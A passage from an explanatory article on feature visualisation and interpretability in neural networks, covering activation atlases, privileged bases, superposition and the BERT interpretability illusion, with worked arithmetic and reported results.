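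Without these additions, a weighted sum may not give a gradual transition. Suppose we scale both channels so that their highest possible activation is 1. If they trade off linearly, as in one of Hamblin and colleagues' pairs, the best image at t = 0.25 still activates only the first channel, because (1, 0) scores 0.75 and an even mixture of (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.5. The best image switches abruptly to the second channel when t passes 0.5. If the channels combine freely, the target is (1, 1) for every t between 0 and 1. A real optimiser stops at local peaks, so its results will be less clear-cut. But the mixture in the finished image can still be quite different from the weights in the objective. Researchers can easily check this by running the image through the network and recording both activations.

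### Channels that mattered for a prediction

Choosing two channels by eye is impractical in a layer with hundreds of them. The 2017 *Feature Visualization* article reports having "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions". One way to select a direction is to start from something the network did.

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) selects the six coordinates of a feature vector that contributed most to a particular prediction. It measures contribution with integrated gradients, which multiply a coordinate's activation by the average gradient of the class score as the whole vector grows from zero to its actual value. It then synthesises an image that maximises the equally weighted sum of the six coordinates' activations.

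They then fed the synthesised images back to the classifier. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, assigned the original label 92% of the time, and a plain vision transformer did so 11% of the time. When they selected six entries of a sparse autoencoder instead of six of the network's own coordinates, the transformer's rate rose to 99% and ResNet-50's fell to 83%.

Keeping the label is a limited test, because the six coordinates were chosen from those that already supported it. An image can also raise a class score without showing anything a person would recognise, as the static classified as a bell pepper did. But the transformer's images preserved the prediction 11% of the time with the original coordinates and 99% of the time with learned directions. The network and the procedure were the same, so the choice of what to add up caused the difference. The original coordinates did better for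 the convolutional networks, so the advantage of learned directions here depends on the network.

### Activation atlases

Photographs can also supply the weights. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* recorded the activation vector at one position of a photograph and visualised that vector as a direction. The picture gives an impression of everything the layer registered about that patch, but it covers a single patch of a single photograph. Carter and colleagues extended the idea to a million photographs and called the result an activation atlas. They build it as follows:

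1. They run a million random ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and record the activation vector at one random position in each, avoiding the edges. In the middle layer mixed4c, each vector has 512 numbers.
2. They arrange the million vectors on a plane with UMAP or t-SNE, two algorithms that try to keep similar vectors close together.
3. They lay a grid over the plane and average the vectors in each cell.
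4. They synthesise an image for each average, using the cosine-weighted objective, and place it in its cell.

They can also scale each image by the number of vectors in its cell and label it with the class it supports most. They estimate this support by taking the dot product of each vector with the gradient of a class score and averaging the results. In early layers, the estimates are tiny and the top classes are fairly arbitrary.

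*Simple Activation Atlas* does the same on a smaller scale, with 100,000 vectors and a 20 by 20 grid, or about 250 vectors per cell on average. It skips cells with ten or fewer vectors. Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 vectors were often enough.

The synthesis step also uses whitening, which keeps directions in activation space with large activations across ordinary photographs from dominating. For every pair of channels, the notebook averages the product of their activations over the dataset, which gives a matrix C. It then multiplies the target vector by the inverse of C.

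Suppose fur and curves often occur together, so that C has 2 on its diagonal and 1 elsewhere. Whitening turns the target (1, 0) into (0.67, −0.33), so the optimiser adds fur and suppresses the curves that usually come with it. A target of (1, 1) becomes (0.33, 0.33), which has the same direction. Whitening seems to emphasise what distinguishes a target from typical patches, which may be part of why it improves the pictures. Carter and colleagues write that they "don't yet fully understand this phenomenon". The notebook also applies the cosine term to the whitened target, so the finished image is not simply a picture of the cell's average.

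The atlas of mixed4c has animal heads in one corner, then fur, legs and feet, bare ground, beaches and open water. Elsewhere it has people, text, and round fruit sorted mostly by colour. Sand and water are separate in this layer, but the last layer before the output has a cell where they appear together. Both layers associate them with the class "sandbar".

### What an average can invent or hide

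The average of several vectors may not resemble any of them. If half the patches in a cell produce (6, 0) and the other half produce (0, 6), the average is (3, 3). The atlas then shows a furry curve, even though no patch in the sample contained one. The sand and water cell could have arisen this way. One would have to look at the individual vectors and the patches they came from to find out.

Averaging can also hide a minority of patches. If 95 patches produce (6, 0) and five produce (0, 6), the average is (5.7, 0.3), which is only about three degrees from pure fur. The picture would not reveal the other five patches. Carter and colleagues warn that the wrong cell size can hide important features, and in some of their atlases they link cell size to zoom level so that viewers can see finer divisions.

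The layout is meant to prevent bad mixtures by putting similar vectors together, but reducing 512 dimensions to two places some dissimilar vectors near each other. A clustering algorithm such as k-means, which groups vectors in the original space, would make each average closer to real activations. Carter and colleagues tried k-means and two alternatives but rejected them, partly because the pictures were "subjectively worse and less interpretable" and partly because they wanted an atlas that people could zoom into. The less attractive pictures may have been more accurate, and Carter and colleagues leave the best trade-off as an open question.

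Sampling determines what can appear. With one random position per photograph, an object that covers 1% of the grid will supply a vector from only about one in a hundred of the photographs that contain it. Grass and sky will supply vectors far more often because they cover more of the grid. Combinations of features that the dataset lacks will be missing even if the network could represent them, but an optimiser working directly on two channels can find them.

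The arrangement of an atlas also needs caution, because UMAP and t-SNE can produce different maps from the same vectors, and similar features end up in unrelated places in the atlases of two layers. Carter and colleagues trace a path from water through beach to rocky cliffs, but they drew it on the flat map afterwards, so it may not be smooth in the original space.

### What an atlas can support

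A channel picture supports, at best, a claim about what makes one filter respond in any image, whereas a cell in an atlas supports a claim about the whole layer's response to a set of photographs. The cell shows that some patches of those photographs produced activations whose average lies near that point in the atlas. Carter and colleagues sometimes go further and call parts of an atlas "text detectors" or "ground detectors", but a cell full of text shows only that the layer as a whole responds to text in a distinctive way.

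Atlases can still suggest testable claims about behaviour. In an atlas restricted to the class "great white shark", one cell looked like a baseball, perhaps because a baseball's red stitching resembles a shark's open mouth. Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top answer changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, the answer became "baseball". They then tested ten patches for each of several such pairs of classes, using 1,000 training images of the original class. The patches produced the intended class in about two out of five images, or one in two when Carter and colleagues could choose the best corner and size.

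They compared each patch with one of random noise, to check that the effect didn't come just from covering up the original animal. The results are good evidence that the network responds similarly to the two patterns and that this affects its answers, but less direct evidence about the cell, because a pasted baseball changes many activations at once.

How well people can read an atlas depends on which classes they have to tell apart. Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, built atlases for a transformer that classifies microscope images of tissue. They used t-SNE and plain averages, and made each image by minimising its squared distance from the average. Four pathologists assigned the synthesised images to classes. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.58 for tissue types, 0.82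 for broad cancer groups and 0.11 for finer subclasses.

The pathologists also disagreed more about real images of the classes that overlapped in the atlases. Gustav and colleagues conclude that the atlases reflect genuine ambiguity in the tissue. This is plausible, but averaging across neighbouring subclasses would also blur the pictures, and agreement scores can't separate the two effects. They acknowledge that agreement among pathologists doesn't validate the model and that the pictures don't faithfully reconstruct how the model makes its decisions.

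An atlas separates hundreds of patterns that DeepDream would merge into one image, but it too carries no information about individual channels, however readable it is. Rotating the axes with a matrix R preserves the angles between the recorded vectors as well as their lengths. Apart from randomness in the layout algorithm, the same patches land in the same cells, and each average v becomes Rv. The whitened dot product also keeps its value:

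(Rh)·(R C⁻¹ Rᵀ)(Rv) = h·C⁻¹v.

The optimiser therefore produces the same images. Carter and colleagues compare channels to the letters of an alphabet and the common combinations in an atlas to words. An atlas made from any other set of perpendicular axes would contain the same combinations, so we can't use it to determine whether channels are the right basic units.

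## Theory: when individual channels should be meaningful

An activation atlas looks the same whichever perpendicular axes we choose, but the network's computation may depend on the axes. Whether a layer's channels differ from other directions depends mainly on what the network does next with the channels' values.

### Two linear steps leave the axes arbitrary

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, start from a network without any nonlinearity. Its first layer turns the input x into activations W₁x, and its second layer multiplies those by W₂. Let O be any rotation. If we replace W₁ with OW₁ and W₂ with W₂O⁻¹, the activations rotate but the output stays the same for every input:

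W₂O⁻¹ · OW₁x = W₂W₁x.

In the toy layer with one channel for fur and one for curves, the furry patch was at (3, 1), and the earlier rotation moved it to (2.6, −1.8). In the original network, the second layer can get the amount of fur from the first channel, which is 3. In the rotated network, it can weight the two channels by 0.6 and −0.8, which gives 1.56 + 1.44 = 3. Both networks measure fur equally well, but a picture of the first channel would show fur in the original network and a mixture of fur and curves in the rotated one.

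The same substitution works with any invertible matrix in place of O. In a layer like this, a channel is no better a target than any other direction.

### A ReLU singles out the axes

Convolutional networks usually apply a ReLU to each channel separately, which removes most of the freedom. Suppose we rotate the two channels by 45 degrees before the ReLU. A patch with only curves, (0, 1), moves to (−0.71, 0.71), and a patch with both fur and curves, (1, 1), moves to (0, 1.41). The ReLU turns these into (0, 0.71) and (0, 1.41). The second is now twice the first, so any linear step that follows treats fur with curves as a stronger version of curves alone. Without the rotation, the ReLU would have left both patches unchanged, and the next layer could have distinguished them.

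Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, work out exactly which changes the next layer can still undo. For a nonlinearity σ, they look for invertible matrices A such that some invertible matrix B satisfies

σ(Av) = Bσ(v) for every v.

If A passes this test, multiplying the next layer's weights by B⁻¹ restores the original function.

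| Nonlinearity | Changes that the next layer can undo |
|---|---|
| None | Any invertible matrix |
| ReLU or leaky ReLU | Reordering the channels and multiplying each by a positive number |
| Sigmoid | Reordering the channels |

Multiplying a channel by a positive number before a ReLU can leave the network's output unchanged. For example, doubling the channel before the ReLU also doubles it afterwards, so halving the next layer's weights on that channel cancels the change. This doesn't work with a negative multiplier, because the ReLU then sets the values it used to keep to zero.

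Reordering and rescaling channels hardly affect a single channel's picture, since multiplying an objective by a positive number doesn't change which image maximises it. But they do affect mixtures of channels. If we double the fur channel and halve the next layer's weights on it, the network computes the same function, but the direction (0.6, 0.8) now gives fur twice as much weight. The meaning of an "equal" or "random" mixture therefore depends on channel scales, which the network's function doesn't determine.

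Godfrey and colleagues also prove that if every permitted reordering and rescaling maps a finite set of rays from the origin onto itself, then all of those rays lie along channel axes. They suggest that this result could justify the usual focus on individual channels, but only in layers with a suitable nonlinearity.

### An incentive without a guarantee

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the term privileged basis for axes that the architecture makes special in this way. The paper treats a feature, such as a curve or a floppy ear, as a direction in activation space. A privileged basis encourages features to align with the axes but doesn't guarantee it.

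Networks have an incentive to give a feature its own channel because a ReLU acts on each channel separately. The network can then apply a threshold to that feature without affecting others. It can also compute the feature's absolute value with two neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If a channel instead holds fur minus curves, the ReLU deletes the fur signal whenever the curve signal is stronger.

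Elhage and colleagues consider several definitions of "feature" and use one in which a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular. The definition also assumes that a large enough network would have pure channels, so it is not evidence that such a network would have them.

If the incentive fully determined the axes, two networks trained from different random weights should learn the same channels, apart from order and scale. Godfrey and colleagues tested something close to this by attaching the early layers of one small image classifier to the late layers of another. When they only reordered and rescaled the channels at the join, accuracy fell by less than about 10% at most layers. A general linear map did better, so the two networks' channels matched only partly.

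Brown and colleagues found less agreement. They matched the neurons of separately trained networks as well as they could and measured how strongly the pairs correlated. Making the networks up to 32 times as wide barely changed the result, and in all but the narrowest networks, untrained networks matched each other better than trained ones did. They also found that later layers could not recover from an arbitrary rotation. Many sets of axes seem to work well, although most don't. One network's channels could still be meaningful, but they would be one of many workable sets.

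In another branch of theory, the axes have no role. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, argue that a network trained to classify recovers the properties behind its images only up to a linear transformation. To illustrate the linearity, they added a vision transformer's vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball, and the sum resembled its vector for a picture of both. The resemblance would be the same after a rotation, so it supports the idea that features are directions but doesn't favour any particular axes. The argument also idealises real networks by assuming that training reaches the best possible solution.

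### Five features in two dimensions

Features can't all have their own axis if there are more features than axes. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent the extra features by giving them overlapping directions.

The standard illustration represents five features in two dimensions as arrows of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart. An arrow at angle θ has a component of cos θ along the first axis and sin θ along the second.

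| Feature | Angle | Overlap with first axis | Overlap with second axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

The first channel responds positively to features 1, 2 and 5, and the second to features 2 and 3. Rotating the axes can't produce a channel that responds positively to only one feature, because any direction has at least two of the five arrows within 90 degrees of it. Even feature 1's own direction responds positively to at least one other feature.

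Elhage and colleagues found this pentagon by training a small network to compress a list of feature values x into fewer numbers, h = Wx, and then rebuild the list as

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is one feature's arrow. To read a feature, the network measures how far h lies along that feature's arrow, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. If only feature 1 is on, with strength 1, the five readings before the bias and ReLU are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a bias of −0.31 removes the small positive ones. The bias also reduces feature 1's reading to 0.69, but the network can compensate by lengthening its arrows.

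The scheme fails when several features are on together. The arrows for features 2 and 5 add up to (0.62, 0), which is also what feature 1 produces at strength 0.62, so the two cases cannot be distinguished in any later step. But if each feature is on in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, a given pair is on together in only 0.25% of them.

Two dimensions exaggerate how much any two features have to overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, give a lower limit for the worst overlap among d arrows of length 1 in m dimensions:

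√((d − m) / (m(d − 1))).

The limit is 0.61 for five features in two dimensions, but only 0.04 for 10,000 features in a layer with 512 channels. A trained layer may not come close to the limit, but wide layers have room for many directions with little interference between any two of them.

Overlap also means that a feature visualisation of exactly the right direction can include features that don't belong to it. Suppose an optimiser maximises the direction of feature 1 and can switch on each feature up to strength 1. Drawing feature 1 gives a score of 1, and adding features 2 and 5 raises the score by 0.31 each, so the highest-scoring image contains all three. Cosine weighting doesn't prevent this, because the three arrows add up to (1.62, 0), which points exactly along feature 1. Top images would mostly avoid the problem, since the three features rarely occur in the same photograph.

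### When neurons in toy networks share features

Shi and colleagues use a small example to explain why training might favour storing two features in a single number. Each feature independently equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A network that stores only the first feature and always outputs 0 for the second has an expected squared error of p. A network that stores the first as +1 and the second as −1 gets both right unless both equal 1, when it gets both wrong, so its expected error is 2p². Sharing is better whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.05, it reduces the expected error from 0.05 to 0.005.

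Which features a network represents depends on their importance as well as their rarity. Elhage and colleagues gave each feature an importance, which set how heavily training penalised errors on it. With five features in two dimensions and every feature usually on, the network represented only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was off 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged as two opposite pairs. When each was off 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as the pentagon.

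*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler quadratic loss. Important features each get their own dimension, unimportant ones get none, and those in between can share dimensions. Shi and colleagues report that sharing can be the best solution in this model only if the features' kurtosis, E[f⁴]/E[f²]², exceeds 3, though other models have different thresholds. For a feature that equals 1 or −1 with total probability p and is otherwise 0, the kurtosis is 1/p, so it must be nonzero less than a third of the time to meet this condition.

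The hidden layers in these models are linear, so the pentagon can sit at any angle to the axes. To study individual neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer. They gave this network five neurons and ten features of decreasing importance. For each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest error.

| How often each feature is on | Features represented | Neurons with one feature | Neurons with several |
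|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 20–50% | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 15% | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 12% | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| 5–8% | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| 4% or less | 10 | 0 | 5 |

In the last row, each feature corresponds to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so if every feature has its own pair, each neuron helps represent four features. A picture of one neuron would then mix four features, while the sum of a feature's two neurons would identify that feature.

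Elhage and colleagues point out that the hidden ReLU in this network does nothing useful and that the network bypasses it where possible. They therefore trained another network, with 100 features and 40 neurons, to output the absolute value of each feature, which requires a nonlinearity. When features were on at least 30% of the time, every neuron represented one feature. At 10% a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1% all of them were highly polysemantic. In between, some neurons were polysemantic and others represented a single feature, which tended to be one of the most important.

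Many of the mixed neurons had a large weight on one feature and small weights on others. If a neuron has a weight of 2 on cats and 0.5 on cars, nearly all its strongest activations will come from cats, while its weaker activations will be a mixture. Both the top images and an optimised picture could then make the neuron look monosemantic. Unit 55 differs because its synthesised images clearly show both cats and cars.

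The toy networks also suggest which features are likely to share a channel. Features that often occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions, and features that never did tended to get opposite ones. Cat faces and car fronts rarely occupy the same patch of a photograph, so representing both in one channel should cause few errors. But unit 55 responds positively to both, whereas if they had opposite directions, one would raise its activation and the other would lower it. The theory therefore explains why the two features share a channel better than it explains why both activate it.

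Elhage and colleagues argue that their results fit what researchers see in real networks. In InceptionV1, for example, the proportion of polysemantic channels rises with depth. Features in later layers are more specific and therefore rarer, and rarer features led to more sharing in the toy networks. This is encouraging, but a prediction made in advance would be stronger support, and depth changes many things besides rarity. Elhage and colleagues expect the mixture of pure and mixed neurons to generalise, but are much less sure about the geometric shapes.

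### Mixed channels without a shortage of dimensions

A polysemantic channel isn't proof of superposition. Suppose the directions for fur and curves are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the channel axes. Both channels then respond to both features, but there are only two features in two dimensions, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own axis. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, calls this the trivial way for a representation to be distributed over many neurons. For the same reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by the overlap between feature directions, which rotation doesn't change, and not by how many things a neuron responds to.

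Chance can also put two features on one neuron. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) studies networks with at least as many neurons as features. The weights start out random, so one neuron may happen to be the best match for two unrelated features, such as dogs and aeroplanes. If something in training rewards sparse activity, the best-matching neuron for each feature gradually takes over that feature, so the same neuron can end up representing both.

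Different features often start out with the same best neuron. With 256 features and 1,024 neurons, there are 32,640 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 1,024 chance of sharing a best neuron. On average, about 32 pairs do, even though there are four neurons for every feature. Training separates some of these pairs and leaves others sharing a neuron. Fewer pairs probably remain shared if their features often occur together, because the network then makes errors that push them apart.

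A rotation would not fix this kind of mixing. If two features lie on exactly the same axis, only the sign or size of the activation can distinguish them within that layer. When the signs are opposite, maximising the channel would show one feature and minimising it would show the other.

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) provides further evidence that the course of training affects how many neurons have a single meaning. Starting the neurons with negative biases was enough to make them about as monosemantic as those in the best network trained with an explicit penalty on activity, and the error on the task was lower.

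Some apparent polysemanticity may also come from how people label the inputs. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a language-model neuron that detects a single written word may seem polysemantic because the word has several senses. A channel in an image network could also seem polysemantic if it responds to one visual property that the observer has no name for, although this seems unlikely for unit 55.

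A better set of perpendicular axes is enough to undo a rotation, but separating features in superposition requires more directions than there are channels. Shi and colleagues note that a list of neurons with several labels isn't enough to tell which of the two is the cause. Showing superposition in the strong sense requires recovering more features than the layer has dimensions.

### The residual stream of a transformer

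A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each image patch or word. Each block of the network reads this vector through one linear map and adds its result back through another. We can therefore rotate the residual stream and adjust all these maps to compensate, as in the network with two linear layers. The symmetry argument gives us no reason to expect the residual stream's coordinates to be special, but it does for the neurons inside a block's MLP, a small network that applies a nonlinearity to each neuron.

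Trained transformers have special residual coordinates anyway. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) examined a language model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. If features pointed in random directions, the coordinates of each vector should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, and a random rotation brought it down to almost exactly 3.

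They then tested possible causes:

- **Normalisation.** The usual normalisation step, LayerNorm, depends slightly on the axes. They replaced it with a version that gives the same result in any rotated coordinates, but the extreme values remained.
- **Rounding.** Computers store numbers with limited precision, which might favour keeping large and small values in separate coordinates. But rotating the finished model's weights barely changed its loss.
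- **Shared axes in training.** They trained a model with a fixed rotation between the residual stream and the blocks. It performed as well as the original. The kurtosis in the residual stream was now about 3, but the vectors still had extreme values when expressed in the axes that the blocks used.

The last result suggests that the special axes are a side effect of training rather than a requirement of the model. The main remaining possible cause was Adam, the optimiser that adjusts the weights. Adam divides each weight's update by an estimate of the typical size of that weight's gradient. If the gradient for two weights is (4, 1), plain gradient descent changes them in the ratio 4 to 1, whereas Adam's first step changes them about equally. If we rotate the axes so that one of them points along the gradient, Adam's first step follows the gradient. With Adam, training therefore depends on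 the axes even when the network's function doesn't.

Elhage and colleagues stopped short of concluding that Adam was responsible for the privileged basis in the residual stream. Caples and Neuhaus later trained a 12-million-parameter language model with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam, and its residual stream had no privileged basis. This is direct evidence for Adam's role, at least in a small language model.

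A coordinate with extreme values doesn't necessarily represent a concept, because the optimiser could produce those values for numerical reasons while the features lie in other directions. Researchers who treat each hidden dimension of a vision transformer as a channel, as Zhu and Cangelosi do, therefore have a stronger theoretical case for neurons inside the MLP than for coordinates of the residual stream. A similar distinction applies to convolutional networks with residual connections. ResNet-50 applies a ReLU to the output of each residual block and ConvNeXt does not, so the argument for single channels applies to block outputs in ResNet-50 but not in ConvNeXt.

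### What each kind of target should show

The possible arrangements of features lead to different expectations for channels, random directions and learned directions:

| Arrangement of features | Single channel | Random direction | Accurate learned direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature per axis | One feature | Several features | One feature, the same as some channel |
| Perpendicular but rotated off the axes | Several features | Several features | One feature |
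| More features than dimensions | Several features, perhaps with one dominant | Several features | Mainly one feature, with traces of others |

If channels are clearly more selective than random directions, features align at least partly with the axes. If they are no more selective, the incentive to align has had little effect in that layer. Channels should lose their advantage where no nonlinearity acts on them, and *Toy Models of Superposition* implies that the advantage should also shrink in later layers, where features are rarer.

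If learned directions outperformed channels, that would show that the channel axes are not the best targets, but the features could be either in superposition or simply rotated relative to those axes. Superposition also implies that a layer should have more distinct, selective directions than channels.

Learned directions could fail to show an advantage even if features lie off the axes, because the method that finds them may be inaccurate. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the entries of sparse autoencoders can become polysemantic when features often occur together. Some features may also be impossible to capture with a single direction. Shi and colleagues cite studies of language models in which some concepts span several dimensions or vary along a curve.

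These expectations all concern how a target responds across many images, so a single synthesised picture is a poor test of them. In a layer with 512 channels, a random direction of length 1 gives a typical channel a weight of about 0.04, but the largest weight is usually about three times that. If the channels can't all be strongly activated at once, the optimiser can reach the highest score by activating one heavily weighted channel and leaving the rest weak. The picture may then look as clean as one made for a single channel, even though photographs of many unrelated things would activate the same direction.

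## Inspecting images for random directions

If channels are better targets than other directions, the images that activate them should look more coherent than those that activate random mixtures of channels. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the two by eye in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and saw no difference.

### Digits and photographs

They compared the top images for single units with the top images for random directions in the same layer, using only images the network had not seen in training. They didn't synthesise any images for this comparison.

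They began with a network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The paper shows the top images for four units and four random directions, about ten for each, and describes what each row of digits has in common:

| Single units | Random directions |
|---|---|
| Lower round stroke | Upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke |
| Upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke | Lower left loop |
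| Left, upper round stroke | Round top stroke |
| Diagonal straight stroke | Right, upper round stroke |

Without the headings, it would be hard to guess which column describes the units. Each column has one description with an "or" in it.

Szegedy and colleagues repeated the comparison on AlexNet, a larger network that classifies ImageNet photographs, and again found the rows meaningful for both neurons and random directions. They concluded that "the natural basis" (the neuron basis) "is not better than a random basis" for inspecting a layer. They also suggested that the semantic information in high layers lies in the whole space and not in the individual units. They compared this to word embeddings, whose individual coordinates are unlikely to mean anything because the vectors are stable only up to a rotation. The analogy is imperfect because AlexNet applies a ReLU to each unit and word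 embeddings don't.

The images show that some random directions have coherent top images, but they are much weaker evidence that units have no advantage. Szegedy and colleagues judged the rows by eye, describe no blind rating, and don't say how many units or directions they examined or how many looked coherent. If 95% of units and 60% of random directions looked coherent, four random directions would all look coherent about one time in eight even if nobody selected them, and someone choosing which rows to print would easily find four.

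Visual similarities are also easy to find in images of digits. Several rows consist almost entirely of 2s, and ten 2s will usually share a round top and a diagonal stroke, whatever the direction represents.

### A lower rate in InceptionV1

*Feature Visualization* reports a similar comparison in InceptionV1, using both top images and synthesised ones. Random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than channels. The article calls this result broadly consistent with both Szegedy and colleagues and the Network Dissection project, which found single channels interpretable more often than random directions. The result is consistent with Szegedy and colleagues' observation that random directions can look meaningful, but not with their conclusion that the neuron basis is no better.

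The article gives no rates, and according to a caption, its random directions were hand-picked for interpretability. Its examples therefore show only that some random directions are interpretable. The claim about rates rests on the experience of a team that had visualised every channel in the network. That experience deserves some weight, but readers can't check it.

The synthesised images are useful because they don't depend on which photographs a collection contains. But a clear image may reflect one heavily weighted channel rather than the whole direction.

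### Why a random direction can look coherent

Superposition research offers a simple explanation. Shi and colleagues write a layer's activations as a sum of features,

h = Σ_i f_i w_i,

where w_i is the direction of feature i and f_i is how strongly that feature is present. The features are sparse, so most of the f_i are zero for any given image. The score along a random direction v is then

v·h = Σ_i f_i (v·w_i).

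Each feature contributes its strength multiplied by its overlap with v. By chance, v overlaps some features more than others, so images that contain those features rank highest.

A hypothetical layer with 256 dimensions and 1,000 features illustrates how large the effect could be. The example assumes that each feature has an independent random direction of length 1, and that a feature has strength 1 when it is present.

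Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, prove that random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly all close to perpendicular, with angles that follow a normal distribution around 90 degrees. In 256 dimensions, the overlaps have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√256, or about 0.06. Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, gives an upper bound on the expected maximum of n normal values with standard deviation σ:

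σ √(2 ln n) = 0.0625 × 3.72 = 0.23.

The expected value is somewhat lower, about 0.20 based on the more precise constants in Ma and Tian (2025), *Revisit on the Convergence Rate of Normal Extremes*.

The best-matching feature therefore overlaps v about three times as much as a typical feature does. If each image contained just one feature, and at least nine images contained the best match, then the top nine images would all show that feature. If the feature were a dog's face, a viewer would reasonably call v a dog-face direction, although v is nearly perpendicular to the dog-face feature, at an angle of about 78 degrees.

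The second-best feature would have an overlap of about 0.18, so small differences in strength would be enough to put both features among the top images. Images that contain many features at once are a bigger problem for coherence, because the small overlaps add up:

| Features present in an image | Contribution of the best match | Typical size of the others' combined contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
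| 3 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

When each image contains three features, the one that best matches v usually still determines the ranking, but with twenty, an image without a dog's face can easily outrank an image that has one. If v were exactly the dog-face direction, the dog's face would contribute 1 instead of 0.20, and the other nineteen features would seldom outweigh it. Channels that align with features should therefore look coherent under a wider range of conditions than random directions do, which would fit the lower rate for random directions in InceptionV1.

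The same arithmetic weakens Szegedy and colleagues' broader conclusion. Suppose a layer has 256 features and each has its own channel, so the neuron basis is as meaningful as it could be. A random direction has an overlap of about 0.06 with a typical feature and about 0.18 with the feature it overlaps most. If few features are present at a time, the direction's top images will look coherent. Random directions can therefore produce coherent images even when every unit represents exactly one feature.

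Real networks depart from these assumptions in ways that could make random directions look even more coherent. Fur, ears and snouts occur in the same photographs, so the top images for a direction that slightly favours all three will be very similar. Features also differ in strength, and an unusually strong one could appear in the top images for many directions.

### One neuron with three explanations

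An experiment on text shows how badly a coherent set of top examples can mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a language model that can represent a sentence as a vector of 768 numbers. They collected 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels.

Among the Quora questions, the ones that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the most activating sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters pulling things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Each source alone would have suggested a clear explanation of the neuron, but the three explanations have nothing obvious in common.

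Bolukbasi and colleagues then counted how often this kind of coherence appears. They looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or a random draw, and recorded any pattern they found. Two people rated each set:

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Number of sets | Both raters found a pattern | Raters disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of one neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
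| Highest score along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

People found far fewer patterns in the random draws than in the sentences ranked by activation, so ranking clearly produces coherent sets. But ranking by a neuron seemed to work no better than ranking by a random direction. The number of sentences that fitted each pattern was also almost the same, at 6.8 out of ten for neurons and 6.9 for random directions.

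The samples are small, and Shi and colleagues point out that the paper gives no confidence intervals. A rough calculation gives a 95% interval of about 20 percentage points either side of zero for the difference between neurons and random directions, so the paper could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either. The 768 numbers are also coordinates of BERT's residual stream, so we can infer little from a tie there about channels that pass through a ReLU.

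Bolukbasi and colleagues propose several causes of the illusion. One is that sentences from the four sources occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, distinct enough that a linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's source. The sentences furthest along a given direction therefore lie in a different region for each source.

A second cause is that sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along a direction may simply be neighbours, whether or not the direction means anything. To test this, they measured how closely the distances among the top sentences matched the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The match was better for directions with a pattern than for those without one (0.026 against 0.010). The difference was statistically significant, but both values are low on a scale that runs to 1, so this explanation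 may be incomplete.

Unusual sentences also reached the top for many neurons. Among the Quora questions, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest took 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in the lists of 56 neurons. These outliers do not fully explain the illusion, which persisted after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 10% of sentences.

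Differences among the six raters were another source of error. The most cautious found 0.56 patterns per direction and the most generous found 1.6.

Some directions in BERT had a consistent relationship to the text. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five groups by their activation of a neuron, and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from one group to the next. This happened for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs within a single source, compared with 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four sources for 1.9% of pairs, far more than chance would produce if the sources were independent. This test uses the whole range of activations, so it can find relationships that the top ten sentences don't show.

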